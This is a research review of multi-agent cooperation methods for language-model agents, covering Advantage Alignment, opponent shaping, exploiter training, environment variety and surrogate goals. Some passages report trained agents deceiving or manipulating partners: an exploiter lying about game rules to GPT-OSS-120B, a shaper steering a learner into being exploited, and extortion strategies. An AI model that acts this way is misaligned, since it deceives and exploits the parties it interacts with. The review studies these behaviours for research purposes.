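Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, attribute part of the method's success to an early push towards cooperation. They trained small networks in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, using a learned predictor of future points to calculate advantages. Early in training, the agents improve faster than the predictor, so most rounds look better than expected and the sum of past advantages is positive on average. The formula therefore behaves somewhat like a joint reward until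 the predictor catches up.

The language-model version has no such predictor, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. Its advantages sum to zero within each group of comparison games, as in the four-game example above, so there is no early push.

The language-model version instead has an *agent buffer*, a store of earlier versions of the agent. The partner is one of these versions in half of the training games and the current version in the other half. This keeps a single recent version that has turned greedy from dominating the agent's experience. The buffer takes little storage because training changes only a small set of added weights, and only those need to be saved for each version.

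### The price of being conciliatory

For the main tests in Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained three kinds of agent from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. One learned from the joint reward, one used Advantage Alignment, and one learned from its own points and became greedy. The table shows each kind's average points per round with each kind of partner, over eight training runs.

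| Agent | With a joint-reward partner | With an Advantage Alignment partner | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

Joint-reward agents score close to the maximum of 50 points when paired with each other. Against a greedy partner, they earn 17.5 points, less than the 25 that simple cooperation should earn, while the partner earns 50.6. If the greedy agent always asks for all ten coins, the two scores imply that the cooperator got only about 3.4 coins when it had the winning hand, although it would have got five by asking for all ten. It must then have asked for too little in some of those rounds, perhaps because it believed a false claim about its partner's hand.

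Advantage Alignment agents earn 26.2 points against a greedy partner, which earns 30.0. This is close to the 27.25 points that a tit-for-tat player would earn if it lost only the first of ten rounds, with its partner also earning 30.0. In one sample game, an agent responded to a greedy proposal by becoming greedy itself, then returned to cooperation two rounds later, after its partner had done so.

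Advantage Alignment produced reciprocating agents in six of the eight runs and greedy ones in the other two, so the overall average of 41.6 points combines two different outcomes. If the greedy pairs earned 27.5 points, the six reciprocating pairs must have averaged about 46. A developer who trained only one agent would have had about a one in four chance of getting a greedy one.

The greedy agent earns the most with a joint-reward partner and with a greedy partner, so reciprocating earns more only if some partners reciprocate too. Based on the table, in a population of Advantage Alignment agents and greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents would earn more once they make up about a tenth of the partners an agent meets.

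Whether a conciliatory or a cautious agent does better also depends on its partners. With joint-reward partners, the joint-reward agent earns 5 points more than the Advantage Alignment agent. With greedy partners, it earns 8.7 points less. It is therefore the better choice only if fewer than about 36% of its partners are greedy. The joint score again hides the joint-reward agent's lower earnings with greedy partners, because a joint-reward agent and a greedy one earn 68.1 points together, while an Advantage Alignment agent and a greedy one earn only 56.2.

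### Taking advantage of cooperators

Protecting oneself from greedy partners is different from treating generous ones fairly. The test partners in Split No-Comm were two simple programs. One always gave each item to whoever valued it more, and the other always asked for everything.

| Players in Split No-Comm | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 109.8 |
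| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy program | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Cooperative program and greedy program | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperative program | 134.0 | 102.7 |

Two perfect cooperators would earn 127.5 points each, so the Advantage Alignment agent exploited the cooperative program. Two of the eight runs had turned greedy in this game too. But even if those two earned what the greedy program does, the other six would average about 131 points, compared with 114 for the cooperative program. In Trust-and-Split, a similar calculation gives the two sides roughly equal scores, so the greedy runs may account for most of the difference there.

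The formula allows such behaviour. An agent loses nothing by taking a little more from a partner that cooperates whatever happens. An agent trained this way reciprocates with partners that retaliate, but it isn't necessarily conciliatory towards those that don't.

### Training an exploiter against a frozen agent

Fixed partners test only for weaknesses their designers thought of. A more demanding method is to freeze the finished agent and train a new one against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own points. The new agent then has many chances to find any weakness in the frozen one.

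Piche and colleagues first did this with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the new agent began to exploit it, and the gap between their scores kept growing. Some of the new agent's gains came from lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one published example it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

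The team then froze Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them in the same way. The new agents didn't find a way to exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate, as one would expect if the frozen agents play something like tit-for-tat.

The result is the strongest evidence in the study, but the Advantage Alignment agents had already trained at length in Trust-and-Split, and GPT-OSS-120B had never trained in it. The difference in how well they resisted exploitation could come partly from familiarity with the game. It would be fairer to compare them with a frozen agent that had learned the game from the joint reward, by training an exploiter against it. That agent's losses to greedy partners suggest that the exploiter would succeed, but greedy partners don't adapt to the agent as an exploiter would.

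Trust-and-Split also makes cooperation easy to discover. Against tit-for-tat, a greedy move gains an average of 2.5 points in that round and loses 25 in the next. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 and then loses 3. A learner would notice the larger penalty much sooner. Repeating the test in the prisoner's dilemma would show whether the agents can still teach an exploiter to cooperate when the penalty is smaller. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested robustness only by experiment and have no worst-case guarantee, so another exploiter might still succeed.

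### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out what each part contributed, the team removed one at a time and trained three runs of each version in each game. The scores are the average points per round when agents play themselves. The last two rows show the theoretical scores for pairs that always act greedily or always cooperate.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
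|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the agent buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the partner term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Two greedy players | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperators | 3.00 | 127.5 | 50.0 |

The partner term is essential, because without it all the runs became greedy in every game, even with the agent buffer.

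The buffer made runs less likely to become greedy in Split No-Comm. Without it, scores barely varied between runs and averaged almost exactly the greedy score, so all three runs must have become greedy. This would happen less than 2% of the time if each run had a one in four chance of becoming greedy, as with the full method. In Trust-and-Split, the version without the buffer scored slightly higher than the full method. This doesn't show that the buffer is useless there, because three runs would all succeed 42% of the time even if each had the same one in four chance of failing.

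The group comparison mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and messages make scores vary a lot from game to game. Comparing games with the same hands separates skill from luck. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the players' choices are random, so removing the comparison changes nothing.

### Asking a model to play tit-for-tat

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary if a prompt can produce the same behaviour. Piche and colleagues tested this by giving an untrained model specific prompts to play tit-for-tat. In Split No-Comm, for example, the prompt defined cooperating as asking for none of an item the partner valued more, all of an item the model valued more, and half of an item they valued equally.

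The prompted model played roughly like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't cooperate reliably in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only had to repeat its partner's last letter. In the other games, it had to decide whether a set of proposals counted as cooperation and then work out its own proposals.

This is a weak baseline because it tests only whether an untrained model can follow a complicated instruction. A stronger model might follow the same prompt well. GPT-OSS-120B had no instruction to retaliate when the new agent learned to exploit it. An experiment could tell it to play tit-for-tat and check its partner's claims, then train another exploiter against it. The result would show how much of the protection requires fine-tuning. A scaffold could also do the bookkeeping. In Split No-Comm, the values and past proposals are public, so a few lines of code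 could play tit-for-tat perfectly.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

Opponent shaping doesn't have to lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one agent, the *shaper*, to influence another that was learning in the ordinary way. Both were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, the model that Tennant and colleagues used.

The two agents played five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after each episode, but the shaper updated only after all five, using its total points. The shaper also received a running count of the outcomes. It could therefore learn that a concession in the first episode would earn it more points in the fifth, after its partner had learned from the concession.

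| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the scores imply that the shaper defected on a cooperating partner in about 97% of the rounds. It had first reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady for a while so that its partner would keep cooperating, and finally cut it to almost nothing. The partner ended up earning 0.10 points a round by cooperating, although it could have earned 1 by defecting.

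The same method made both players better off in the stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of the runs ended with both players hunting hares. With a shaper, the runs ended with both hunting stags. The difference comes from the game, because a selfish player in the stag hunt wants its partner to cooperate and has no reason to betray a partner that does.

The shaper's reward can also affect whether both players cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, and both players then learned to cooperate. But when they rewarded the shaper for the joint payoff, it cooperated while its partner defected. The joint-reward agents had the same weakness in Trust-and-Split.

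Unlike this method, Advantage Alignment trains an agent mostly with copies of itself, which also try to shape their partners. These copies retaliate during training when the agent tries to exploit them, whereas the shaper's victim never learned to retaliate. Freezing an agent after training also protects it from this kind of manipulation, because it no longer learns. An Advantage Alignment agent that kept learning after its release would need a different test, in which a shaper tried to change its behaviour over many games.

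### New partners in the same game

The Advantage Alignment agents' reciprocity carried over to partners they hadn't met in training, including some trained specifically to exploit them. But Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and tested it only in that game, with the same payoff rules and prompts. Their experiments show transfer to new partners but don't test transfer to new games or wordings.

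In the prisoner's dilemma, A always means cooperate, so the agent may have learned only to start with A and then copy the partner's last letter. That habit would protect it against an exploiter just as well as understanding that the partner had betrayed it. Split No-Comm requires a little more, since the agent has to read values that change every round. But the values are always 1 or 10, so an agent could learn to ask for all of anything worth 10.

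The training also seems fragile. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from another family, with the prompt and settings that had worked for Qwen in Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. Different settings might have worked, but the successful results all come from Qwen2.5.

The two greedy runs, out of eight, had a related problem. The training program's probabilities for the model's text stopped matching the ones the model had used to generate it, which made the updates unreliable. The model's language then drifted, and it often failed to follow the required answer format. The team also found that behaviour could depend on the requested answer format, and settled on one that worked. An agent trained with one format may therefore behave differently when another company's software asks for proposals in a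 different format.

All three games have only two players. Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment with small networks in Melting Pot's seven-player apple game, where five copies of the agent played with two unfamiliar exploiters. Its average rescaled score was 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best of the other methods. But a score above 1 is another sign that the upper limit of Melting Pot's scale is too low, and the team had picked the best of ten training runs. If these networks failed about as often as the language models, that choice would hide the greedy runs.

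Researchers could test transfer directly, without further training, by putting the agent trained in Split No-Comm into Trust-and-Split and comparing it with the untrained model and with an agent trained on the joint reward in Split No-Comm. If it gave coins to the partner who valued them more, and stopped doing so after a lie, it would have learned something more general than the rules of one game. If it asked for all ten coins every time, or gave them all away, its robustness would be specific to Split No-Comm.

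## Varying the partners or the games during training

Piche and colleagues trained each agent in one game, against copies and earlier versions of itself. A trainer who wants cooperation to carry over further could vary the partners, the games or both. During training, an agent has to take into account whatever changes from one game to the next but can ignore whatever stays the same.

### Many partners in one game

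In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks in a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks are *sequence models*, which read events in order and predict what comes next. Language models are also sequence models, but far larger.

The payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, so cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. In training, each network played half of its games against another network and half against simple programs. Each program was defined by five probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The trainers drew these probabilities at random, so the programs varied widely. The network got no information about what kind of partner it had.

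A simplified case shows what the network had to learn. Suppose a program cooperates with probability *a* after the network cooperates and with probability *b* after it defects. Compared with defecting, the network loses 1 point now by cooperating and gains 2(*a* − *b*) points on average in the next round, so it scores higher by cooperating only if *a* − *b* is above one half. If *a* and *b* are random numbers between 0 and 1, that is true of one program in eight. The network does best by defecting against the rest, including any that always cooperate.

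To score well, the network therefore has to work out what kind of partner it has from the first rounds and then choose the best reply. Adapting to information in the input without changing the weights is called *in-context learning*. Weis and colleagues first trained networks against only the programs and then tested them with particular fixed strategies. The networks found the best reply to each strategy within a single game.

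### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that looks for the best reply to its partner is vulnerable to *extortion*. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation its partner's best reply and still keep most of the gains. For example, suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects earns nothing. One that always cooperates earns 0.2 points a round on average, so cooperating is its best reply, even though the extorter earns 1.4. An agent that always defected could not be extorted, because it would not respond to this incentive.

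To test this, Weis and colleagues froze a network that had trained against the programs, then trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one. With the team's own training method, it scored about 0.9 points a round, more than the frozen network but slightly less than the 1 point it would have got from mutual cooperation. With a standard method, it scored about 1.25.

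The team then trained two extorters against each other, and they became more cooperative. Under the 60% rule, a player gives up 1 point with each cooperative move and gets back 1.2 points on average in the next round, so training favours more cooperation for both players. As each one cooperates more often, the other has more to gain by doing the same, and their scores approach 1 point a round each.

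In an experiment with ten random seeds, networks that trained against the programs and each other from the start ended up cooperating with each other under both training methods. They ended up defecting against each other in two variations of the experiment. In one, the team removed the programs, so the networks had no reason to learn to adapt. In the other, the team told each network which partner it had. A network with that information can presumably keep a separate rule for other networks and defect against them from the first round, so they can't extort it into cooperating.

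The second variation could be a problem for language-model agents. They may be able to recognise copies of themselves by their writing style, much as the winners of the Melting Pot contest recognised their own side by its movements. Recognition would then work like a label, and the pressure to cooperate might disappear. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The result also depends on the training method. When two extorters trained with the standard method, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later switched to defection, depending on the random seed. The team's own method trains the network to predict its partner's moves and the resulting points. The network uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead before it chooses a move.

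Only the partners varied during training. The payoffs and available moves stayed the same, and every program based its moves only on the previous round, so the tests with fixed strategies used partners of a familiar type. Weis and colleagues also do not report training an exploiter against the finished cooperators, a test that Piche and colleagues' agents passed. That test would matter here because the finished cooperators still adapt to their partners, and the first frozen network was exploitable for that reason.

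Variety among partners was essential in this experiment, which may help explain a result from Piche and colleagues. Their agent buffer also varied the partners, but only by using earlier versions of the same agent, and without opponent shaping the agents became greedy in every run.

### One partner in many kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) compares varying the partners with varying the environments in training for *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a partner without practising together first.

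In one study's first game, two players earn points while they stand on different green squares, one on each side of a grid. Either player can take either square. Two copies of an agent that train together settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down. If an agent is then paired with one from another training run that learned the opposite convention, both head for the same square. Training with many partners can teach an agent to go up if its partner goes down, but this rule fails if the squares move.

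Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent with a copy of itself and moved the squares and starting positions in every game. No fixed direction works then, so the agent has to look at where the squares and its partner are. The researchers tested these agents on the layout the other agents had trained on, which these agents had not seen in training. Paired with partners from other training runs, they scored 0.931, while perfect play scores 0.955. They did better than the agents that had trained on that layout.

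A harder version of the game added pink squares to the green ones, and players could earn points on either colour. The agents with varied training still did best, but their score on the held-out layout fell to 0.404. Agents trained against many partners scored 0.251 on that layout, which they had trained on, and 0.005 on new ones.

The main experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering onion soup. Researchers usually test agents in five standard kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and kept the five standard ones out of training. They trained each method for three billion steps.

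| | Trained on varied kitchens, with a copy of itself | Trained in one kitchen, with varied partners |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard kitchens, new partners | Higher score, although the kitchens were new to the agent | Lower score, although the agent had trained in the kitchen |
| 100 generated kitchens, new partners | Works in many of them | Zero in all 100 |

After another 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen, copies of the agent did better in that kitchen but worse in the 100 new ones. A developer who specialises a general agent for one task may likewise make it less general.

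Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. With people, the agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher than those trained by *Fictitious Co-Play*, which uses a pool of partners saved at different points in their own training, but lower than those trained by E3T, in which the partner makes some of its moves at random. The E3T agents had already trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents trained on varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and bumped into them less often.

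### What a shared goal leaves out

Both cooks in Overcooked get the same points for each soup. A partner can be slow or confused, but it can't gain by making the other cook worse off. Overcooked is therefore not a mixed-motive game, so the results don't show whether an agent can resist exploitation.

They may even encourage a habit that would hurt agents in other games. Jha and colleagues noticed that their agents got out of people's way, even when this lowered the score, and suggest that the agents had learned this as a general norm. In a kitchen, stepping aside slightly lowers the score for both cooks. In a game of chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always steps aside earns 1 point against a partner that never does, and the partner earns 4.

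### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues also combined the two kinds of variety by training an agent on varied kitchens with a partner that moved at random half of the time. The score in the five standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They suggest that the random partner added too much noise and that the agent would have needed a larger network and more training.

A later project from the same laboratory succeeded with a different kind of partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained six agents on varied layouts, each playing with a copy of itself. They saved each agent early, midway and late in its training to get partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with these saved versions, which no longer learned, also on varied layouts. The new agent was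 also trained to predict what would happen next in the game.

Their first test qualifies the earlier finding. Two players had to go to the same one of two goals, with new goal positions, new partners or both. Agents trained with varied layouts alone handled new positions well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied layouts and varied partners. This is roughly what would happen if each training run had settled on one of two equally common conventions, since two independent runs would then agree half of the time.

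In Overcooked, agents trained with both varied partners and varied kitchens also beat those trained with varied kitchens alone, in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. They scored highest of the six kinds of agent tested with 73 human players, but the six did not include E3T, which had the best scores with people in the earlier study. The comparison with varied kitchens alone is also uneven, because the new method trains seven agents and the older one trains one.

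Removing the prediction task lowered the scores. Predicting the next moment of a shared game requires some idea of what the partner will do, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that the agent had formed one. A simple classifier could detect from the agent's internal state whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also put an onion in the nearest pot and left the other pot to a skilled partner, but tended to finish a soup by itself when the partner was unskilled.

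Weis and colleagues' networks also learned by predicting and worked out how their partners behaved during play. But prediction alone is not enough, since E3T also trains an agent to predict its partner, and it failed when combined with varied kitchens. Partners with consistent habits may explain the different results, because an agent can learn little about a partner that moves at random half of the time.

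### A sequence of games that lowered payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, varied the games without training any weights. Four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) played a sequence of games together. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson from the record. The experimenters put the lessons at the start of the players' prompts in the next game, so any transfer had to come through a few sentences of text.

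A *curriculum* is a sequence of training tasks that get harder. This one went from a two-player prisoner's dilemma to a four-player one, each three rounds long, and then to a short public goods game. The test was a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each of the four players received 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier was 1.6. After contributing, players could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player.

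| Games before the test | Lessons | Average payoff in the test (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game | Strategic | 199.0 |
| Same games as the full curriculum, in random order | Strategic | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | Strategic | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum | Neutral, such as advice to consider the options carefully | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4% compared with no preparation because its lessons encouraged defection. One lesson from the four-player prisoner's dilemma was that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". In the first round of the test, a DeepSeek player cited the lessons from that game as its reason for defecting. Madmoun and Lahlou call this *learned pessimism*, and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined after the full curriculum, compared with under 5% after neutral lessons.

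The payoffs also show that players punished each other. If nobody contributes or punishes, each player keeps 20 tokens a round and ends with 200. Contributions can only raise the group's average above that, so an average of 153.6 means that punishment destroyed at least 46 tokens per player. The lessons apparently left the models cooperating less and also engaging in costly punishment.

The size of the loss is less certain than the percentage makes it look. In another experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou ran what appears to be the same game without preparation, and the average payoff was 184.4 instead of 211.7. Neutral lessons, which contained no strategy, also raised the average payoff by 39 tokens over no lessons, to 251. Small changes in the prompt, or differences between batches of runs, can evidently change the result considerably. The reported cooperation rate doesn't help, because it is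 0% for the neutral lessons, yet players must contribute at least 43% of their tokens to average 251.

Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that their curriculum began with games in which defecting is the better choice, and that they did not try lessons written by people, a curriculum that starts with cooperative games, or fine-tuning. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about written advice, but it doesn't show that training on several games fails. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a public goods game carried over to other games, and *Pedagogical Games* reports that it carried over to unrelated environments.

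### One word before choosing

In a separate experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou let each player in a four-player stag hunt send the group one word before choosing. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all three other players hunt it is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt it. The threshold was 50% in the two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperation requires more trust in each partner in the larger group. When four different models played without messages, none ever hunted the stag. With messages, they hunted it 48.3% of the time, and the most common word in successful rounds was "stag".

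A message can work here because nobody has a reason to lie. A player who plans to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt the stag. In a public goods game, however, a player who keeps its tokens gains when others contribute. Messages there raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. At those contribution rates, players would have earned about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them if nobody had punished. Punishment therefore reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and about 158 with them.

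With a multiplier of 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 gives players back one full token for each token they contribute. Contributing then doesn't lower a player's own payoff, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

The stag hunt figures also need some caution because two of them seem inconsistent. When the group consisted of two pairs of models from the same family, the cooperation rate stayed at about 50% with messages, yet the average payoff was exactly 30 points with no variation. That payoff would require every player to hunt the stag in all three rounds.

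### The training methods side by side

| Study | Weights trained? | What varied | What was held out | What changed | Can a partner gain by exploiting the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weis and colleagues | Yes, small networks | Partners | Particular fixed strategies, in the same game | Networks cooperated with each other instead of defecting | Yes |
| Jha and colleagues | Yes, small networks | Layouts | Layouts and partners | Higher joint scores on both | No |
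| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, small networks | Layouts and partners | Layouts and partners | Higher joint scores than with varied layouts alone | No |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, curriculum | No, lessons in the prompt | Games | A public goods game with punishment | Payoffs fell by 27.4% | Yes |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, messages | No | Whether players could send a word | No training, so nothing to hold out | Cooperation in a stag hunt rose from 0% to 48.3% | No |

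None of the experiments that trained weights varied the payoffs. Even Jha and colleagues' kitchens all had the same rules and the same reward for a soup, so their "new environments" were new maps of one game. The results support varying partners and surroundings to improve transfer to new partners and surroundings, but not to new games.

Fine-tuning experiments with language models suggest that varying the payoffs during training would help agents adjust to new ones. Tennant and colleagues' joint-payoff model, trained on fixed payoffs, kept cooperating when new payoffs favoured defecting, while Lu and colleagues' moral agent, trained on varied payoffs, adjusted its choices to the payoffs. But Lu and colleagues never varied the label of the cooperative first move, and their self-interested agent chose that label in every test.

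The proportions matter as well as the variety. In Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum, the early games rewarded defection, and the models concluded that they should defect and applied this to a game where it lowered their scores. Defection was also the best response to most of the partner programs in Weis and colleagues' study, but the networks did not conclude that they should always defect. They played thousands of games with both kinds of partner and lost points whenever they misjudged one, so they learned to check which kind they had. The models in the curriculum received a general conclusion but no practice in telling when it applied.

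## Training a response to threats, and its side effects

Most trainers of cooperative agents want the behaviour to spread to as many situations as possible, but some responses are useful in one kind of situation and harmful in others. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents react to threats in a particular way. They tested whether this reaction carried over to new threats and whether it spread to situations without threats.

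The response comes from a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that a person gives an agent so that threats will target that goal instead of something the person cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann gave the idea its name in a blog post a year later.

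Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions, and Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob unless he meets a demand. Bob could have instructed his agent beforehand to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

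### Why the bargain can stay the same

Suppose Alice demands $150 from Bob and always carries out her threat if the agent refuses. Running the advertisements would cost her $100 and cost Bob $400 in lost sales. If the agent gives in 70% of the time, Alice gains 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = $75 on average, and Bob loses 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 400 = $225.

| Alice's threat | How often the agent gives in | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
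|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 70% | +$75 | −$225 |
| Burning $100, agent minds it equally | 70% | +$75 | −$105 |
| Burning $100, agent minds it too little | 40% | $0 | −$60 |
| Burning $100, agent minds it too much | 90% | +$125 | −$135 |

If the agent minds both threats equally, Alice does as well as before and Bob is $120 better off, because a refusal no longer costs him anything. Bob still pays the $150 just as often, so a surrogate goal doesn't make an agent harder to extort. It also wouldn't protect the agent from the greedy partners that exploited Piche and colleagues' joint-reward agents.

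In the table, Bob does well with an agent that cares too little about the burning, but Alice would not choose that threat against such an agent. She would go back to the advertisements, which earn her $75, and Bob would lose $225 as before.

An agent that minds the burning threat too much can attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. With these figures, Alice profits from a threat on average only if the agent gives in more than 40% of the time. If the agent gave in to the advertising threat 35% of the time, she would lose an average of $12.50 by making that threat, so she would leave Bob alone. But if the same agent gave in to the burning threat 60% of the time, she would gain an average of $50 and Bob would lose an average of $90.

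Baumann's original post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk), recommends choosing a surrogate goal that is as independent as possible of what the person already cares about. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both it and the person's original goal. Even with independent goals, a threatener might threaten both to make the threat bigger.

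### Four ways to install the goal

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods. In one of their test scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who runs a restaurant, to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it.

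The simplest method is a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat $1,000 burned in a threat like $1,000 spent on harming the user. The prompt also includes short examples labelled as surrogate threats, other threats or no threat.

The second method is supervised fine-tuning. The team recorded how a model answered the ordinary threat, then trained it to give the same answer to the surrogate threat. In the simplest version, the training answers never mention surrogate goals, so a model would read that ScamCo will burn money and learn to reason as if the company had threatened to spread rumours. Oesterheld and colleagues had thought this might confuse the model, but write that it worked surprisingly well.

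The third method is a scaffold that calls the model three times, each time with a fresh prompt:

1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text with an ordinary threat of the same cost.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if it found no such threat.

In the last step, the model sees only the story about rumours, so it can't reason that David has nothing to lose if ScamCo burns its own money. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

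The fourth method is the same scaffold with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

### What counts as a correct response

The team used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, on topics from shoplifting to military coups, then reviewed each one twice by hand and corrected most of them. Every scenario has an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

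Without special instructions, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to install. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote a long prompt about which threats deserve a response. In one of its examples of a threat to ignore, someone threatens to waste their own resources. A surrogate goal has to override that advice, which may be one reason adding a second prompt worked poorly.

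The modified model should give in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary one, whether or not giving in is wise. To measure the unmodified model's rate, the team asked it about the ordinary threat 20 times in each scenario and counted how often it gave in. The error for a scenario is the squared difference between the two models' rates, so rates of 30% and 50% give an error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The team averaged this error over the scenarios. Comparing only the average rates would miss a model that gives in equally often overall but in different scenarios.

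Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so chance alone would produce errors. If both true rates were 50%, the expected squared error would be 0.25/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.025, equivalent to a difference of about 16 percentage points. The team subtracted an estimate of this chance error from each result. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can fall below zero when the two rates are close.

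### Results by method

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to surrogate threats matches the target | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
| Response to ordinary threats stays the same | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Refuses pointless threats at least as often as before | Varies by model | Generally yes | Yes |
| Average change when money may burn without a threat | A bit over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
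| Scores on general ability tests | Large drop for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Fine-tuning the rewriting step didn't change the overall findings for the scaffold. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the scaffold because it has the fewest side effects.

The ranking of fine-tuning above the scaffold is somewhat uncertain because the comparison is largely between fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and scaffolds around other models. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model often refused to do the scaffold's rewriting step, presumably because it involves writing a threat. With the scaffold, it produced valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, so the team greyed out those results.

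Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the stronger GPT-4. The two sets had matched shares of answers that involved giving in to threats, so the reasoning in the answers probably explains the difference. A small model may apply its own way of reasoning to a new situation more easily than one copied from another model.

### New stories with the same threat

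The fine-tuned models trained on 69 scenarios and were tested on the other 32, which had different people, businesses, demands and sums of money. But GPT-4 had written both sets from the same kind of instructions, every surrogate threat was to burn money, and the only choice was whether to give in. Good results therefore show only that the response carries over to new stories about the same threat.

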